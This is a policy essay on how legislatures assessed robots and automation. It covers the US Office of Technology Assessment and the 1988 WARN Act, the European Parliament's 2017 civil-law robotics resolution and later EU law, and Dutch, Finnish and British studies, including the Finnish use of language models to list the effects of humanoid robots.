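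The prediction about national employment held up. American unemployment fell from 7.5 per cent in 1984 to 5.3 per cent in 1989. Factories employed about 18 million people in both years and still employed more than 17 million in 1995. Robots numbered only in the tens of thousands in the early 1990s, many of them in car plants. The office also correctly predicted that factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years.

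These successes are less impressive than they look. With so few robots in use, a forecast of small national effects was fairly safe, and the office stressed that trade and the business cycle affect factory jobs more than machines do. The bolder long-term claim had no date, so it could not be checked against events in the 1990s.

The prediction about particular workers is harder to judge. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986) drew on a government survey of people who had lost jobs between 1979 and 1984. Of the 5.1 million who had held their jobs for at least three years, nearly half came from manufacturing. Machine operators, assemblers and repairers made up 22 per cent of these displaced workers but only about 7.5 per cent of the workforce. The pattern fits the forecast, but most of these losses came before the 1984 report, during a period that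 included a deep recession. The survey also did not show how many of the jobs were lost to machines and how many to imports.

### Options for Congress

The 1984 report offered Congress four broad strategies: continue existing policy, promote the technology, invest in workers, or combine the last two. The office described the combined strategy most favourably, with administrative and legal burdens as its main drawbacks.

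Under these headings it listed specific measures. Congress could pay for more civilian research, since $56 million of the roughly $80 million in federal money for automation research went to a military manufacturing programme. It could help firms buy equipment, improve statistics on jobs, support retraining, or fund research on stress at work. It could also pass a broad law on the working environment, as Norway and Sweden had done in 1977, which would have set the most far-reaching conditions on factory robots by giving employees some influence over how employers introduced new machines.

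The office's specific options on the pace of adoption covered only how much to speed it up, though the office warned that too much encouragement could lead to ill-considered uses and excessive problems for employees and towns. Few members of Congress would have wanted an option to slow firms down while Japanese and European manufacturers were gaining ground.

The report also suggested legislation to encourage advance notice of technological change. Workers who knew that new machines were coming could work out what training they needed and look for other jobs. Employers often objected that technology was a matter for management alone.

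### The 1988 law on notice of layoffs

In July 1988 Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closure or large layoff. The argument that the office influenced the act rests mainly on two reports from 1986.

*Technology and Structural Unemployment*, published in February 1986, found that displaced workers did better when help started early. Three representatives, William Clay, Silvio Conte and William Ford, then asked the Office of Technology Assessment for a workshop on advance notice, and Senator Orrin Hatch endorsed the request. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, co-sponsored the workshop and surveyed employers. The resulting study, *Plant Closing*, appeared in September.

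In the survey, manual workers received an average of seven days' notice, and only two days where there was no union. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full programme of counselling, job search and training took two to four months to prepare. It called many objections to compulsory notice credible, including the fear that customers and lenders would abandon a firm that announced a closure, but said the costs were harder to document than the benefits.

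The office acknowledged a simple reason for this in a footnote. Most American employers did not have to give notice, and those that expected it to hurt them presumably didn't. Canada offered better evidence. Three American forest products companies accepted Canadian laws or customs on notice, and one of them, which was under a compulsory rule in Ontario, mentioned no difficulty, though all three parent companies strongly opposed compulsory notice in the United States.

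Some of this work reached people who were writing the law. In July 1987 the GAO reported that it had presented its first results at the joint conference in April 1986 and had given them to a Labor Department task force on displaced workers. It had also supplied data to Senators Lloyd Bentsen and Howard Metzenbaum. Metzenbaum introduced the Senate legislation, according to Ohio Citizen Action's *Federal Plant Closing Legislation*, but he may have made up his mind before he received the GAO's data.

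The plant-closing report also became part of the argument over advance notice. *Business Closings*, a later encyclopedia article, contrasts it with a business opponent's claim that notice would scare off customers and endanger credit. The article says the office found such claims "highly exaggerated", which is stronger than the office's own summary. Opponents also cited a consultants' estimate that notice laws would have meant 460,000 fewer jobs between 1982 and 1986 and cost employers $1.8 billion a year. In its *Evaluation of Cost Estimate of Proposed Advance Notice Requirement*, the GAO concluded that the consultants' method did not support those figures. They had compared job growth across countries without allowing for differences in taxes, budgets and monetary policies.

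But the idea was much older than the reports. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that members had proposed notice bills in every Congress since 1973. Ohio Citizen Action, a campaign group, says its work for a state law in the 1970s became the model for the federal one. Ehrenberg and Jakubson, in *Why WARN?*, trace serious debate to the recession of the mid-1970s and the plant closures that followed. They say President Reagan opposed the bill in principle, but election-year pressure kept him from vetoing it.

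The index to the Congressional Record, in govinfo's *Economic Dislocation and Worker Adjustment Assistance Act*, lists a House committee hearing on 17 March 1987, six months after the plant-closing report, and Senate floor debate that July. Members could have used the report on those occasions, but the dates do not show whether they did.

The 60-day notice period also did not come directly from the office's estimate of two to four months, although it matches the low end of that range. According to *Plant Closing Laws* (1987), an attack on the legislation by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, the Senate version of June 1987 would have required 90 days' notice from businesses with 50 or more employees and 180 days' notice from those with over 500. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions* describes the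 final law as a political compromise.

The office may have had more effect on a second 1988 law, which required each state to create a rapid-response unit for displaced workers (Department of Labor, 2013). The 1986 report had found that American agencies were poor at responding quickly when employers did give notice, and business and labour agreed that this needed fixing. The law closely matches that finding, but here too the Labor Department's task force had been working on the same problem. It had reached conclusions by January 1987, when the Heritage Foundation's *The Task Force Report on Displaced Workers* (1987) criticised them.

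The office and the GAO probably gave supporters better evidence and made the predictions of economic damage less convincing. That is a larger contribution to the debate than any documented for the Danish animal experiments panel of 1987. The claim that the reports produced the law is much weaker, because Congress had been considering bills for over a decade and an election made a veto politically risky in 1988.

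### What notice does to a firm that buys robots

The 1984 report had suggested notice of technological change, but the 1988 law requires notice only of job losses. A factory can install any number of robots without telling its workers in advance, as long as it does not close or lay off too many workers at once. The layoff threshold is 500 workers or a third of the workforce, according to Ehrenberg and Jakubson. A warehouse that replaced 150 of its 600 employees with humanoid robots would fall below it.

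Firms can also shrink without layoffs. The Office of Technology Assessment described companies that had cut their workforces by as much as a third in a few years through early retirement, transfers and unfilled vacancies. This is kinder to current employees, but it does not help people who would have applied for those jobs.

Advance notice therefore regulates layoffs, one consequence of automation, but has almost no effect on how fast firms automate. It might delay a purchase slightly if two more months of wages make a mass layoff too expensive. Those wages are unlikely to matter much to a firm spending millions on machines it expects to run for years.

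The benefit to workers was limited. Before the law, only seven per cent of displaced workers reported getting at least two months' written notice. Studies from that period suggested that workers with notice were more likely to move straight into another job. For those who became unemployed, though, earlier notice did not shorten their unemployment, and it generally made no difference to later pay.

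Enforcement was weak, too. The Labor Department has no power to enforce the law, so workers, unions or local governments have to sue. In 1990 Ehrenberg and Jakubson thought compliance looked high, based on conversations with officials and the small number of lawsuits. The GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993) found that employers had given no notice of many closures and layoffs that appeared to meet the law's criteria. The GAO's evidence is better, since there may be few lawsuits only because suing costs more than most workers can recover.

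### Closure in 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government spending. The new Congress stopped funding the office, which closed on 29 September 1995. Unlike the Danish parliament, Congress did not repeal the law that had created its assessment body.

Critics complained that the reports came too slowly, and the robot work gives them some support. The final report came 33 months after the workshop, and the first displacement study took 28 months from the first request. Representatives serve two-year terms, so one who asked for a study could be out of Congress before it arrived. However, the office published interim papers on robots in 1982 and 1983, and it completed the plant-closing study within seven months of the report that prompted it.

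Factory robots spread slowly enough in the early 1980s that Congress lost little by waiting for a study. Shipments of humanoid robots are now growing so fast that a study of them on the same timetable would probably be out of date when it was published.

Critics also accused the office of bias. Its defenders pointed to the evenly divided Board, the outside reviewers and the panels of opposing interests. The robot and displacement reports give the charge little support, since they set out the arguments for leaving policy alone, and the plant-closing report took business objections seriously. But even with a balanced procedure and careful wording, a report that documents benefits and finds little hard evidence of costs helps the side that wants a law.

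M. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor who had sat on the 1984 robot panel, called his newspaper article on the closure "Death by Congressional Ignorance". The office's bipartisan Board could not protect it, and the Board's members for the new Congress had not yet taken their seats when the office closed.

The GAO later took on part of the work, and in 2019 it formed a team for science and technology assessment. Its reports on existing programmes and laws often contain recommendations, and it publishes what became of them. Outsiders can therefore check whether a recommendation was adopted, which was seldom possible with the old office's options. In 1993 the GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Labor Department power to enforce the notice law. It lists the result as "Congress has not acted on this 1993 recommendation."

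## The European Parliament's proposals for robot law, 2016 to 2026

Unlike the US Congress, which could have turned any of its assessment office's options into a bill, the European Parliament cannot propose most laws. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can do that, but Parliament can ask it for a proposal, and on 16 February 2017 it asked for one on robots. Parliament's technology assessment panel had published a study of robots and related machines in June 2016. That study did not start Parliament's work on robot law, which the Legal Affairs Committee had been doing since early 2015.

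### The STOA study

The panel, STOA (Science and Technology Options Assessment), consists of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The Legal Affairs Committee asked STOA for evidence to help a working group on robot law, according to *How will robots change our lives* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016). Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, chaired the group. The study looked ahead to 2050 and covered "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers, robots and artificial intelligence that interact with the physical world.

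Researchers first surveyed technical trends in seven fields, including health care, farming, manufacturing and transport. Technical experts and social scientists then considered how these trends might affect people and wrote scenarios to explore likely worries. Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament* records a workshop for this work in Brussels on 14 January 2016, and a second followed in February. In the last phase, "legal backcasting", the researchers worked backwards from the scenarios to identify laws that Parliament might need to change.

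The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) describes the second phase as a way to identify future public concerns. This phase seems to have relied on experts to imagine what the public would worry about, since accounts of it mention no lay panel. In this respect, STOA worked more like the American office than the Danish Board of Technology.

In the study, Van Woensel and colleagues warned of problems with accountability, liability, data ownership and privacy once machines worked together and made decisions on their own. They also found that lawmakers would have to update safety rules for machines operating close to people. As an example, they asked who would be responsible if a driverless car had an accident while taking an unaccompanied child to school. These warnings were reasonable and identified areas of law for the committee to examine, but they did not specify what rules to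 write.

### The working group's draft

The working group, which the committee had set up on 20 January 2015, included members of the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. It met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and heard from stakeholders, scientists and lawyers, according to Mańko's *New laws needed for robots* (2017).

Delvaux (2016) set out the main proposals in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft report dated 31 May 2016, about a month before STOA's study came out. She proposed a register of robots, a European agency and compulsory insurance, and listed "electronic persons" as a legal option to explore. She did not mention STOA.

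STOA's work may still have reached the group before publication, since the study was meant for the group and the workshops took place months before the draft. Delvaux singled out the STOA team for thanks in the plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). But the group had other advisers, and the Parliament also published a separate legal study of the draft, *European civil law rules in robotics*.

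### What Parliament asked for

In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to define "smart robots" by five characteristics. Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, has at least a minor physical support, adapts its behaviour and is not biologically alive. The fifth characteristic, learning from experience, was optional. Both a humanoid that sorts parcels and a vacuum cleaner that maps the living room meet this definition, so the Commission would have had to decide which categories of robot were advanced enough for a Union-wide register.

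The resolution was weaker than Delvaux's draft on several points. She had called for a new agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, while the adopted text asked the Commission to consider one. She had wanted strict liability as the general rule, so that an injured person would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's behaviour caused it. MEPs asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever was able to reduce the risk.

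The adopted text reversed Delvaux's draft on one point. Delvaux had proposed that the more a robot could learn or act for itself, the less responsibility other parties should bear. Under the adopted text, the responsibility of a robot's trainer would instead increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. The difference would matter a great deal for today's humanoids, whose makers train them on large collections of recorded movements. The draft rule would have reduced a company's responsibility if it sold a less predictable machine.

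Parliament also wanted producers to insure their robots, with a fund to compensate victims where no insurance applied. It asked the Commission to study options including limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, and a registration number for each robot, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits on claims.

Electronic personhood got most of the attention, but Parliament never asked the Commission to introduce it. In its resolution, Parliament listed the idea last among six legal options to study. It suggested that the most sophisticated robots might "in the long run" become electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they caused, but said that for the present a human had to be responsible.

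MEPs also wanted humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times, and wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that recorded their actions and the logic behind their decisions. They asked for common criteria for choosing places where companies could test robots in real conditions. An annexed charter contained a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. The licences were lists of good conduct, and nobody needed one to sell or own a robot.

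### Jobs and the pace of deployment

The proposals most relevant to the pace of deployment were dropped before the final vote. Delvaux's draft would have required companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by replacing staff, and what share of their revenue came from robotics and artificial intelligence. It also urged governments to seriously consider a general basic income. The committee's January 2017 version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), still suggested that lawmakers examine a tax on robots' work to pay for retraining.

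The adopted text included none of this. MEPs asked the Commission to monitor which jobs robots created and destroyed, but companies would not have to report anything. Delvaux complained that her colleagues "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market" (Insurance Journal, 2017). On Twitter she blamed a coalition of the right, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

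Her opponents thought the danger was too much regulation. Kaja Kallas, a liberal who later became Estonia's prime minister, told the plenary that a robot tax would drive engineers out of Europe. Michał Boni, a Polish conservative, preferred training workers to giving them a basic income. Unlike the 2016 draft, the adopted text warned against stifling innovation. It also said that a robot should need testing and approval in only one member state, which would make it easier to sell robots across the EU. On balance, Parliament was asking for conditions on robots and, if anything, for faster deployment.

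### The vote and the Commission's reply

The Parliament passed the resolution by a large majority, but its own records give different vote counts. A European Parliament press release (2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, and news reports repeat those numbers. The procedure file, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The Commission did not have to follow the recommendations, but it had to give reasons if it refused, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained. This gave Parliament, though not STOA, a stronger mandate than the Danish panels had.

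Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, gave an initial response in the debate on 15 February. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* summarises his speech. He welcomed the report and pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots. The Commission was reviewing the 1985 Product Liability Directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. It would need to consult more widely and study the consequences in detail before deciding whether new laws were necessary.

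Moedas promised a review rather than a robot law. He also spoke at length about the EU's €700 million robotics research programme. The Commission replied formally in writing later in 2017 but never proposed the single directive on robots that Parliament had requested.

### Experts against electronic persons

In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, artificial intelligence, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They argued that its supporters overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that science fiction had distorted the debate. A robot with the legal status of a natural person would hold human rights, which they thought would conflict with the rights of people. They also rejected the legal status of a company as a model for robots, because humans direct a company.

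Supporters of electronic personhood reasonably answered the charge of science fiction by pointing out that a company is also a legal person, though nobody thinks it is alive. The status might simply be a way to attach money and insurance to a machine, so that a victim would not have to find out which of several firms had made the mistake.

A robot has only the money that somebody gives it. Under one option in Delvaux's draft, people could have claimed for damage to property only up to the limit of the robot's compensation fund. If a humanoid wrecked a shop and the fund was too small, the shopkeeper would have borne the rest of the loss, even if the manufacturer was rich. Compulsory insurance could pay victims quickly without this drawback, and it does not require the robot to be a person. The signatories were right on the substance, although they were attacking only one of six options.

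Parliament eventually agreed, declaring in a new resolution on civil liability in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### The 2017 online consultation

The 2017 resolution also called for a structured public dialogue on the consequences of robotics. Parliament itself ran an online questionnaire, open to anyone, in the first half of 2017. It drew 298 replies, 259 from individuals and 39 from organisations. Most respondents favoured EU action. The questionnaire closed after the February vote, so the answers could not have shaped the resolution.

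The main weakness of the questionnaire is that its respondents chose themselves. Someone who builds robots, or fears them, is far more likely to find such a questionnaire and finish it than someone who has never thought about the subject, and ten times as many replies would not have corrected this. If Parliament had instead drawn the 259 respondents at random, and everyone drawn had answered, the result would have been accurate to within about six percentage points.

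Respondents also answered alone and without the preparation that a consensus conference provides, so the form recorded the opinions they already had. The answers could still alert officials to a problem they had missed, but could not show what Europeans in general wanted or would want after hearing the arguments.

### What became of the proposals

The Commission spread its response over several laws, most of which cover far more than robots.

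| Proposal in 2017 | What followed | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of smart robots | Laws define machinery and artificial intelligence systems, not smart robots | Changed |
| Register of advanced robots | A database for certain high-risk artificial intelligence systems, with no general register of robots | Changed |
| Agency for robotics and artificial intelligence | An AI Office within the Commission, concerned mainly with general-purpose models | Changed |
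| New law on liability for robots | A revised Product Liability Directive; the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on artificial intelligence | Changed |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No EU-wide scheme for robots | Dropped |
| Black box in advanced robots | A duty to record decisions by some software-based safety systems | Changed |
| Human control at all times | Human oversight of high-risk systems and supervision of autonomous mobile machines | Adopted in part |
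| Electronic personhood | No law; Parliament rejected the idea in 2020 | Dropped |

### EU law and its timetable

The 2023 Machinery Regulation is the most important of these laws for a robot's physical safety. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires that a supervisor be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine from a distance. Where software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. European technical standards supply much of the detail.

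An outside body must check machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour through machine learning. This rule may cover fewer humanoids than it appears to. A maker might avoid the check by using a conventional circuit to stop the robot before it hits someone, even if learned software controls walking and grasping.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that depend on how a robot is used. Since February 2025 it has generally banned employers from using artificial intelligence to infer workers' emotions, for example through a warehouse robot that watches for signs of boredom. Since August 2026 providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with artificial intelligence, unless this is obvious. High-risk systems carry heavier duties, including risk management, record keeping and human oversight. For high-risk systems built into products such as machinery, these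 duties were originally due to apply from August 2027.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to set the date at August 2028. They also agreed to regulate artificial intelligence in machinery mainly through machinery law, so that makers would not face two overlapping sets of rules. Under the agreement, makers of humanoid robots gain a year, and their detailed duties depend on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

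The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and takes account of a machine's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the shopkeeper with the wrecked shop would probably need another basis for a claim.

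In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by someone's fault in using or supplying artificial intelligence. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient injured because a hospital supervised a robot carelessly must therefore rely largely on national law.

None of these laws limits how many robots a company may use. Testing and paperwork may delay a product, especially one from a small firm, but the changes agreed in 2026 reduce that delay.

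### How much STOA contributed

The committee had set up its working group before it asked STOA for the study, so STOA did not put robots on Parliament's agenda. MEPs on other committees evidently used the study, an assessment of ethical risks, as a source on economic benefits. Amendments reproduced on Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation, cite it for an estimate that the digital transformation of manufacturing could add €1.25 trillion in value in 2025.

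Its clearest contribution was to the wording of the charter on robotics, which was only a voluntary code. According to the adopted resolution, the Scientific Foresight Unit, which managed the study, helped draw it up. Most of the charter was already in Delvaux's draft of May 2016, so the unit probably helped before the study appeared.

According to one line of the charter, designers should make sure that people can identify robots as robots. The AI Act's duty to inform people is similar but binding. It may not have come from the charter, because many people had suggested such a rule, and the Commission proposed the act in 2021 after years of work by its own expert group and a much wider debate about artificial intelligence. The duty also requires little of a humanoid's maker, since most customers can see that a machine with a metal face is a robot.

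## Reports to legislators on robots in the Netherlands, Finland and Britain

Members of a national parliament can propose laws themselves and question the ministers who would have to carry them out, so a report written for them can influence law and policy more directly than STOA's could. The Dutch parliament commissioned a study of robots and work in 2015. Ten years later, the Finnish parliament and the British government each published an assessment of humanoid robots. Experts wrote all three reports, and none of the projects included a lay panel.

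### The Dutch study of robots and work

The Dutch study started because Van Weyenberg, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, wanted the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, to investigate how technology affects employment. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Onderzoeksvoorstel naar de invloed van technologische ontwikkelingen op de werkgelegenheid*, advisers on public spending thought the question too broad to answer within a year, so the social affairs committee decided to ask a scientific institute for something quicker. On 27 January 2015 the house approved a study by the Rathenau Institute, with only the right-wing PVV opposed, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Onderzoek door het Rathenau Instituut* (2015).

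The Rathenau Institute studies the social effects of science and technology for politicians and the public. It exists because a committee chaired by the physicist Gerhart Rathenau assessed microelectronics and recommended systematic study of what technology means for society.

The social affairs committee presented the finished study to the house on 16 June 2015, less than five months after the vote, whereas the American robot report took 33 months. The Dutch researchers were quick partly because they collected no new data on workplaces. They reviewed the literature, analysed policy options in the media, and interviewed scientists to check that the review had missed nothing important (Van Est and Kool, 2015, *Working on the robot society*). They also counted software, sensor networks and artificial intelligence as robots, so much of the study is about computing in general.

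They found that since the 1980s automation had reduced demand for medium-skilled routine work, such as bookkeeping, while demand grew for both high-skilled and low-skilled work. Economists used to agree that new technology destroys some jobs at first and creates others within a year or two, but that consensus had begun to break down since 2010.

They also found that whether a machine replaces a worker depends heavily on how the employer has organised the work, as well as on the machine's abilities. Once a firm has split a job into simple tasks, it can automate those tasks or send them abroad far more easily. For example, a hospital that has already separated carrying linen from looking after patients has unintentionally made it easier to use a robot porter.

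The committee asked what policy could do about future effects on employment. Van Est and Kool discussed options but wrote that specific recommendations would need further analysis, so ministers had none to accept or reject.

### The Social and Economic Council and the cabinet's answer

The committee followed up quickly by holding a day of discussions with outside speakers on 7 September 2015, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een hoorzitting* (2015). The agenda listed economists, a director of the employment agency Randstad, a youth union representative and a robot company. Two weeks later the committee asked the government to respond to the study and to use its conclusion when asking for advice from the Social and Economic Council, where employers' organisations and unions sit with independent experts.

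The government sent that request on 30 September. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, described it two months later in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015). He wrote that the government had gratefully used the Rathenau study to frame its questions and had named it in the request as a possible basis for scenarios. The government asked the Council to consider whether Dutch institutions would need to change in different versions of the "robot society", a term he took from the study, and what employers and unions could do. Asscher postponed the cabinet's full response until the Council had reported.

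Asscher's written statement is good evidence that he used the study, but he used it to ask for more advice. The government had written to parliament about technology and jobs before the house approved the study, so the institute can take little credit for the government's interest in the subject, though it can take some for the Council's questions.

The Council delivered an exploration of the subject and a work agenda in 2016. The cabinet answered on 13 February 2017, more than two years after the vote, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, van Economische Zaken* (2017). It responded at the same time to the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which had published its own report on robots and work. The cabinet saw no reason to change policy urgently and thought the next cabinet could continue discussing longer-term questions.

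According to the cabinet's letter, the Social and Economic Council had stressed training, workers' autonomy and the quality of work. It had also argued that new technology often achieves little unless firms change how they work at the same time. The Scientific Council wanted engineers to develop machines together with the people who would use them. Either council's advice could have become a condition on deployment, such as a duty to consult staff before buying robots. The cabinet was sympathetic to both but left workplace changes to employers, unions and workers.

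The cabinet did use the Rathenau study in one definite decision, when it rejected a basic income that some people had proposed in case robots left too few jobs. It wrote that it did so partly because the Rathenau Institute and the Scientific Council expected no great loss of employment in the foreseeable future. The institute's director, Melanie Peters, had been less sure, writing in her foreword to the study that there was "very little consensus as regards predictions for the future". A study that reports uncertainty is easy to cite as a reason for doing nothing, but it supports preparing for bad outcomes about equally well.

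The government clearly wanted robots adopted faster. It had set aside €14.55 million for 2017 to fund field labs that help industry adopt new technology, and its foreign investment agency was drawing up a strategy to attract robotics companies. Neither the funding nor the strategy came from the study.

In May 2025 three left-wing members of parliament asked much the same questions about humanoids. Patijn, Van der Lee and Stultiens (2025), in *Vragen van de leden Patijn, Van der Lee en Stultiens*, pointed to trials at Mercedes-Benz and BMW and asked whether anyone in government was studying the consequences for jobs and social security, and whether the cabinet would consider a tax on robots. By April 2026 other members were worried about having too few robots. Van den Berg and El Boujdaini (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21) en El Boujdaini (D66)*, asked about a report by the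 research institute TNO whose title was a warning that Dutch manufacturing would disappear without robots. A member of D66, El Boujdaini's party, had asked for the original study.

### How the Finnish committee assessed humanoid robots

The Committee for the Future, a permanent committee of the Finnish parliament, assesses technology as part of its work. In 2012 it began to develop a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer, which it used to track 100 emerging technologies in reports in 2013, 2016 and 2018. For its 2025 report on humanoids, the committee hired researchers at the University of Turku, who worked with Risto Linturi, the futurist behind the method. The committee wanted to learn how humanoids might affect society and whether a language model could take over some of the work.

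Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, document the procedure in unusual detail:

1. Two researchers gathered information on 11 robot makers from news, company websites and technical documents. They did this without a language model, so that they would understand the machines themselves.
2. Linturi wrote a general description of a humanoid robot.
3. The team took from the 2018 report its division of society into 20 areas, such as manufacturing, health care and power structures. Each area has a purpose, a dominant way of achieving it and a challenger. In passenger transport the purpose is to move people, private cars and public transport dominate, and driverless services are the challenger. The team had a language model put all 20 descriptions into the same format.
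4. For each area, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT o1 how humanoids could serve its purpose and values, from the point of view of consumers, society and the main organisations involved. They did this twice with identical instructions.
5. The answers contained few harms. The team therefore gave both sets to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked what was missing, with emphasis on risks, including crime and military use.
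6. They had Claude score the robots' likely effect on each area from 1 to 20. The criteria were the money involved, the number of people affected and how deeply the area would change.
7. The team reviewed the output in workshops and chose themes for policy. Claude produced draft text on these themes, which the researchers checked and rewrote.

In his foreword, Ville Vähämäki, the member of parliament who chaired the steering group, assured readers that experts had weighed what was relevant. These experts, the five members of the research team, deliberately kept doubtful items in the lists so that readers could judge the quality of the model's output. An item's presence in a list therefore does not show that any expert thought it likely.

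### Findings and policy questions

Björkroth and colleagues expect the effects to appear over the next 5 to 20 years, first in sectors such as manufacturing and logistics. For manufacturing, the possible effects include mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, new social classes based on who owns robots, better products, the production of illegal goods and a lot of electronic waste. The researchers give no probabilities. They present the lists of effects as a tool for thinking about possible developments, and the scores as rough indications.

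Several of their policy questions are economic. If robots replace wage earners, contributions from wages may no longer pay for social security, and income may shift to the robots' owners. A few suppliers could dominate an industry in ways that competition law does not cover. The researchers also asked how to protect networks of robots from hackers and how to keep civilian machines out of military use.

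The researchers warned that robots might spread faster than the labour market could adjust, and wrote that governments should identify early when they must decide whether to restrict robots in sensitive areas. They also asked whether Europe could adopt technology selectively, as Bhutan does. But they did not turn these ideas into policy options with costs and benefits, as the American office had done with its proposals for factory automation. A Finnish member of parliament who wanted to keep humanoids out of nursing homes for five years would find reasons for concern in the report, but no proposal to vote on.

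The researchers recognised that regulation, standards, subsidies and taxes can speed up or slow down the spread of robots, but they also called the field's progress "unstoppable", and most of their advice is about adapting to it. The chair of the Dutch committee had also called change inevitable when introducing the Rathenau study. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, similarly took up the subject under the title *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026). Someone who starts by asking how to integrate robots is unlikely to give much space to whether a town or a hospital should have them.

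### Language models as assessment tools

The main reason to use a language model is to save labour. The committee had not updated its list of 100 technologies since 2018 because the work took too many people too long. With a model, five researchers could cover 20 areas of society, repeat the exercise and then ask it for whatever they had missed. A small parliamentary office that could never run 20 expert workshops could do the same. Björkroth and colleagues concluded that the model had identified effects more comprehensively than experts had in earlier rounds, and that its scores nearly matched their own.

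Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 2018 study rated 100 technologies in 20 areas, which required 2,000 judgements, while the 2025 study rated one technology in 20 areas. People who could spend all their time on humanoids would also have found more effects than people with 99 other technologies to consider. The researchers who wrote the instructions also judged the results. Agreement between their scores and the model's shows that the model can reproduce their opinion, which is useful, but both could be wrong.

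In 2018 a Facebook group of more than 2,000 members collected news about technologies. Researchers then imagined the effects, and people who knew each area checked the results in workshops. In 2025 researchers used the model for much of the imagining and held no workshops with outsiders, although the method had relied on these to show whether the analysts had misjudged the size of an effect.

This was probably the greatest loss. A night nurse might have told the team that a robot porter is little help on a ward where the only other person awake is a confused patient who is afraid of it. A model can produce such a point if somebody has written it down, but much of what people know about their work is never written down. Running the same instructions twice may produce a few more ideas, but it does not add a second person's experience.

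The choice of questions also mattered, because the models described few harms until the team asked for them. Björkroth and colleagues suspected that GPT was less likely than Claude to describe bad outcomes, but they had asked only Claude to look for them, so the difference may have come entirely from the instructions. Researchers who use a model have to think of asking about harms themselves, whereas members of a Danish consensus conference wrote their own questions, and some would surely have asked about accidents and lost jobs without prompting.

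GPT o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old, and current models would very likely produce better lists with fewer oddities. They still could not give an assessment the political support that worried voters gave to Denmark's limits on animal experiments in 1987, because language models cannot vote or put pressure on representatives when a ministry ignores the report.

Despite these objections, the two methods could be combined. A model could list many possible effects in a few days, and a panel of nurses, patients and citizens could then remove the implausible ones, add what was missing and say which mattered most. The panel could reasonably start with the Finnish researchers' lists.

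### The Finnish report since 2025

Vähämäki ended his foreword with the words "The work begins now." As a next step, he proposed using artificial intelligence to update the 100 technologies in 2026. That would build on the report's experiment with method more than on its findings about robots. There is no clear sign so far that any Finnish law, budget or committee decision is based on the report. Members may have used it in ways that leave no public record, and 18 months is a short time for a study that looks ahead to the 2040s.

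Lotta Hamari, a Social Democrat who chairs another of the committee's steering groups, said in October 2026 that parliament and the committee publish plenty of good information that often gets little notice, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026). Her group had turned its report on children and social media into an audiobook to reach more people. The humanoid report is 272 pages long, and Vähämäki advised busy readers to start with the summary.

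### The British assessment and the ministers' replies

The government's science office produced the British assessment, so no member of parliament had asked for it and no committee was waiting for it. The Government Office for Science's *Rapid Technology Assessments* describes the series as accessible introductions that help departments make better decisions. The assessment of humanoid robots, the Government Office for Science's *Rapid Technology Assessment* (2025), was published on 10 March 2025 and covers evidence up to December 2024.

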